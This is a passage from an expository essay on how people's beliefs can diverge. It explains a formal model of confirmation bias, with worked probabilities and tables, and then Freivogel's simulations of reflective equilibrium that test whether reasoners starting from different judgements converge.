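(1 − *t*) + *qt* > 1/2, which means *q* > 1 − 1/(2*t*).

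If signals are right 75% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. Below the threshold, she sees more opposing signals than supporting ones in the long run, and her wrong favourite eventually loses its lead. Above it, she may keep the wrong favourite forever. More reliable signals raise the threshold, but only to 47% even when they are right 95% of the time.

The first few signals matter so much because they determine which later signals she misreads. If *t* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.5, a wrong favourite that is one signal ahead gains from the next signal with probability 0.625 and loses with probability 0.375. A standard result about random walks gives the chance that it ever loses its lead as 0.375/0.625, or 60%. If it is three signals ahead, the chance is 0.6³, or about 22%, and she is already 96% sure of it, since each signal she counts in its favour multiplies the odds by three.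 The table shows how many people would end up permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis if signals are right 75% of the time.

| Probability of misreading an opposing signal | Probability that the next signal seems to support a wrong favourite | Share who stay wrong for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 22% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% |

In the last row, the first signal alone determines the final belief. In the rows above the threshold, a population with an endless supply of fairly good evidence ends up divided into two camps, each almost certain of its view. The 1962 theorem doesn't apply because these people don't update on the same evidence, even if they all receive the same signals.

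Rabin and Schrag also show that the hypothesis a person favours can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose she thinks she has seen three signals for A and then two for B, again with *q* = 0.5. She is 75% sure of A. But she may have misread signals for B as the second and third signals for A, while she must have read the last two correctly, because she never misreads signals for A as signals for B when she favours A. Someone who knew about her bias would give the first signal its full likelihood ratio of 3, the next two 1.4 each, and the last two 1/3 each. The product is 0.65, which puts the probability of A at about 40%.

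Studies of information distortion give the main assumption some experimental support. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) tested a related model on people judging financial advisers. They report that almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

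Professionals may do something similar. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found that when a company had done particularly well in the year before a share analyst began following it, the analyst's later earnings forecasts were too optimistic. After a bad year, the forecasts were pessimistic, and this effect was larger and lasted longer. These are field data, so analysts who take on a company after a good year may differ in other ways from those who take one on after a bad year.

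Rabin and Schrag's model predicts that people on opposite sides who read one study supporting each side will move further apart on average, because they misread some of the evidence against their view. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment in Guess and Coppock's experiment did not move further apart, so few of them can have mistaken a clear opposing study for a supporting one.

The mistake is permanent only if misreading never becomes less frequent, however much opposing evidence arrives. Suppose *q* is 0.5 for ambiguous signals, but other signals, though no stronger, are too plain to misread. If more than a third of all signals are plain, the average rate of misreading falls below one third, and every wrong favourite eventually loses its lead. A first impression is therefore most likely to last when nearly all the evidence is open to interpretation.

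### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In these models one hypothesis is true and the evidence, read correctly, favours it. But someone seeking reflective equilibrium can only adjust her own judgements and principles to fit each other. Critics since Peter Singer in 1974 have objected that people who start with different judgements may end with different ones that are equally well justified by the method's standards.

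Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. The model starts from a list of sentences on some topic and the deductive links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of sentences chosen as principles. Each combination of theory and commitments gets a score, which is a weighted average of how well it does in three respects:

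- account: how closely the theory's implications match the commitments
- systematicity: how much the theory implies with few principles
- faithfulness: how far the commitments respect those she started with.

The reasoner chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always ends, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

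Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates this with trolley cases. A person starts with three commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and a bystander must not push a man in front of it. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies her commitments about the judge and about pushing, but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 55% for account, 35% for systematicity and 10% for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong after all, so this single principle accounts for everything she now accepts.

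In one of the worked examples, two incompatible principles fit a person's commitments equally well, so the computer picks one of them at random. Two people can therefore start with the same judgements, apply the same standards, and end up disagreeing.

### Whether simulated people reach the same equilibrium

Freivogel generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences, their negations, and between five and eight random arguments linking them. Two simulated people started on each topic with different random commitments. Freivogel counted only the runs that ended in full equilibrium, which requires the best possible score and a theory that implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 runs reached full equilibrium.

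Of these successful starting points, 77% led to a single equilibrium however the computer broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each person had a single equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both had the same one.

Complete agreement is a demanding standard, so Freivogel also checked whether the two sets of commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise came from the method removing contradictions within sets, rather than from people moving towards each other. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, and such a set counts as incompatible with every other set. Similarity, measured sentence by sentence on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

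The results also depend on the weights:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, start and end | Average similarity, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, 55%, 10% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 55%, 35%, 10% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 55%, 20%, 25% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
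| 46%, 10%, 44% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity, which rules out most theories for everyone. Compatibility was indeed highest where systematicity had the most weight. But when the weight of faithfulness was 10%, the share of pairs with exactly the same equilibrium hardly varied with systematicity. That share was lower in both rows where faithfulness had more weight. Each set of weights leaves a different selection of successful runs, so the starting figures differ between rows, and small differences between rows mean little.

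The simulated people all prefer simple theories and mostly give little weight to their starting judgements. These shared standards bring their judgements closer together whether or not the simplest theory is correct.

A more extreme objection is that the method can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible starting sets on each. On a typical topic, 870 of them reached full equilibrium, but at only 22 different endpoints. The method therefore eliminates most combinations of views, but it didn't eliminate any single verdict, because on every topic each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another. Freivogel replies that people who discover such differences should treat them as a reason to keep revising. This is sensible, but the model doesn't include it, so we can't tell from the simulations whether it would bring their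 views closer together.

The simulated people also consider the whole topic at once, so the order in which they meet the cases can't affect them. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead models people who start with a rule and meet cases one at a time. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, they can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the rule, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Everyone reaches an equilibrium, but the group rarely settles on a small number of equilibria. People tend to diverge, and they can do so even when they share a starting rule and intuitions, because they resolve conflicts differently.

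Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that people's influence on one another probably explains much of the agreement in real communities. Neither model includes discussion between people. The studies of review panels suggest that discussion would increase agreement within a group, but that separate groups might still settle on different views.

Experiments support the general idea that people adjust their judgements to fit together. The students in Holyoak and Simon's libel case did this, and people who judged Switch more harshly after seeing Push apparently did too. But the students also aligned opinions that had no logical connection, whereas Beisbart and colleagues' model counts only deductive links. Evidence that people revise their principles to fit their verdicts is weaker, because the shift in philosophers' principles did not replicate. The model's fixed weights, search through every possible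 theory and small topics are also idealisations. Freivogel notes that one detailed application of the method to a real question involved more than a hundred sentences. With that many, ties would probably be more common and two people less likely to reach the same equilibrium than with seven.
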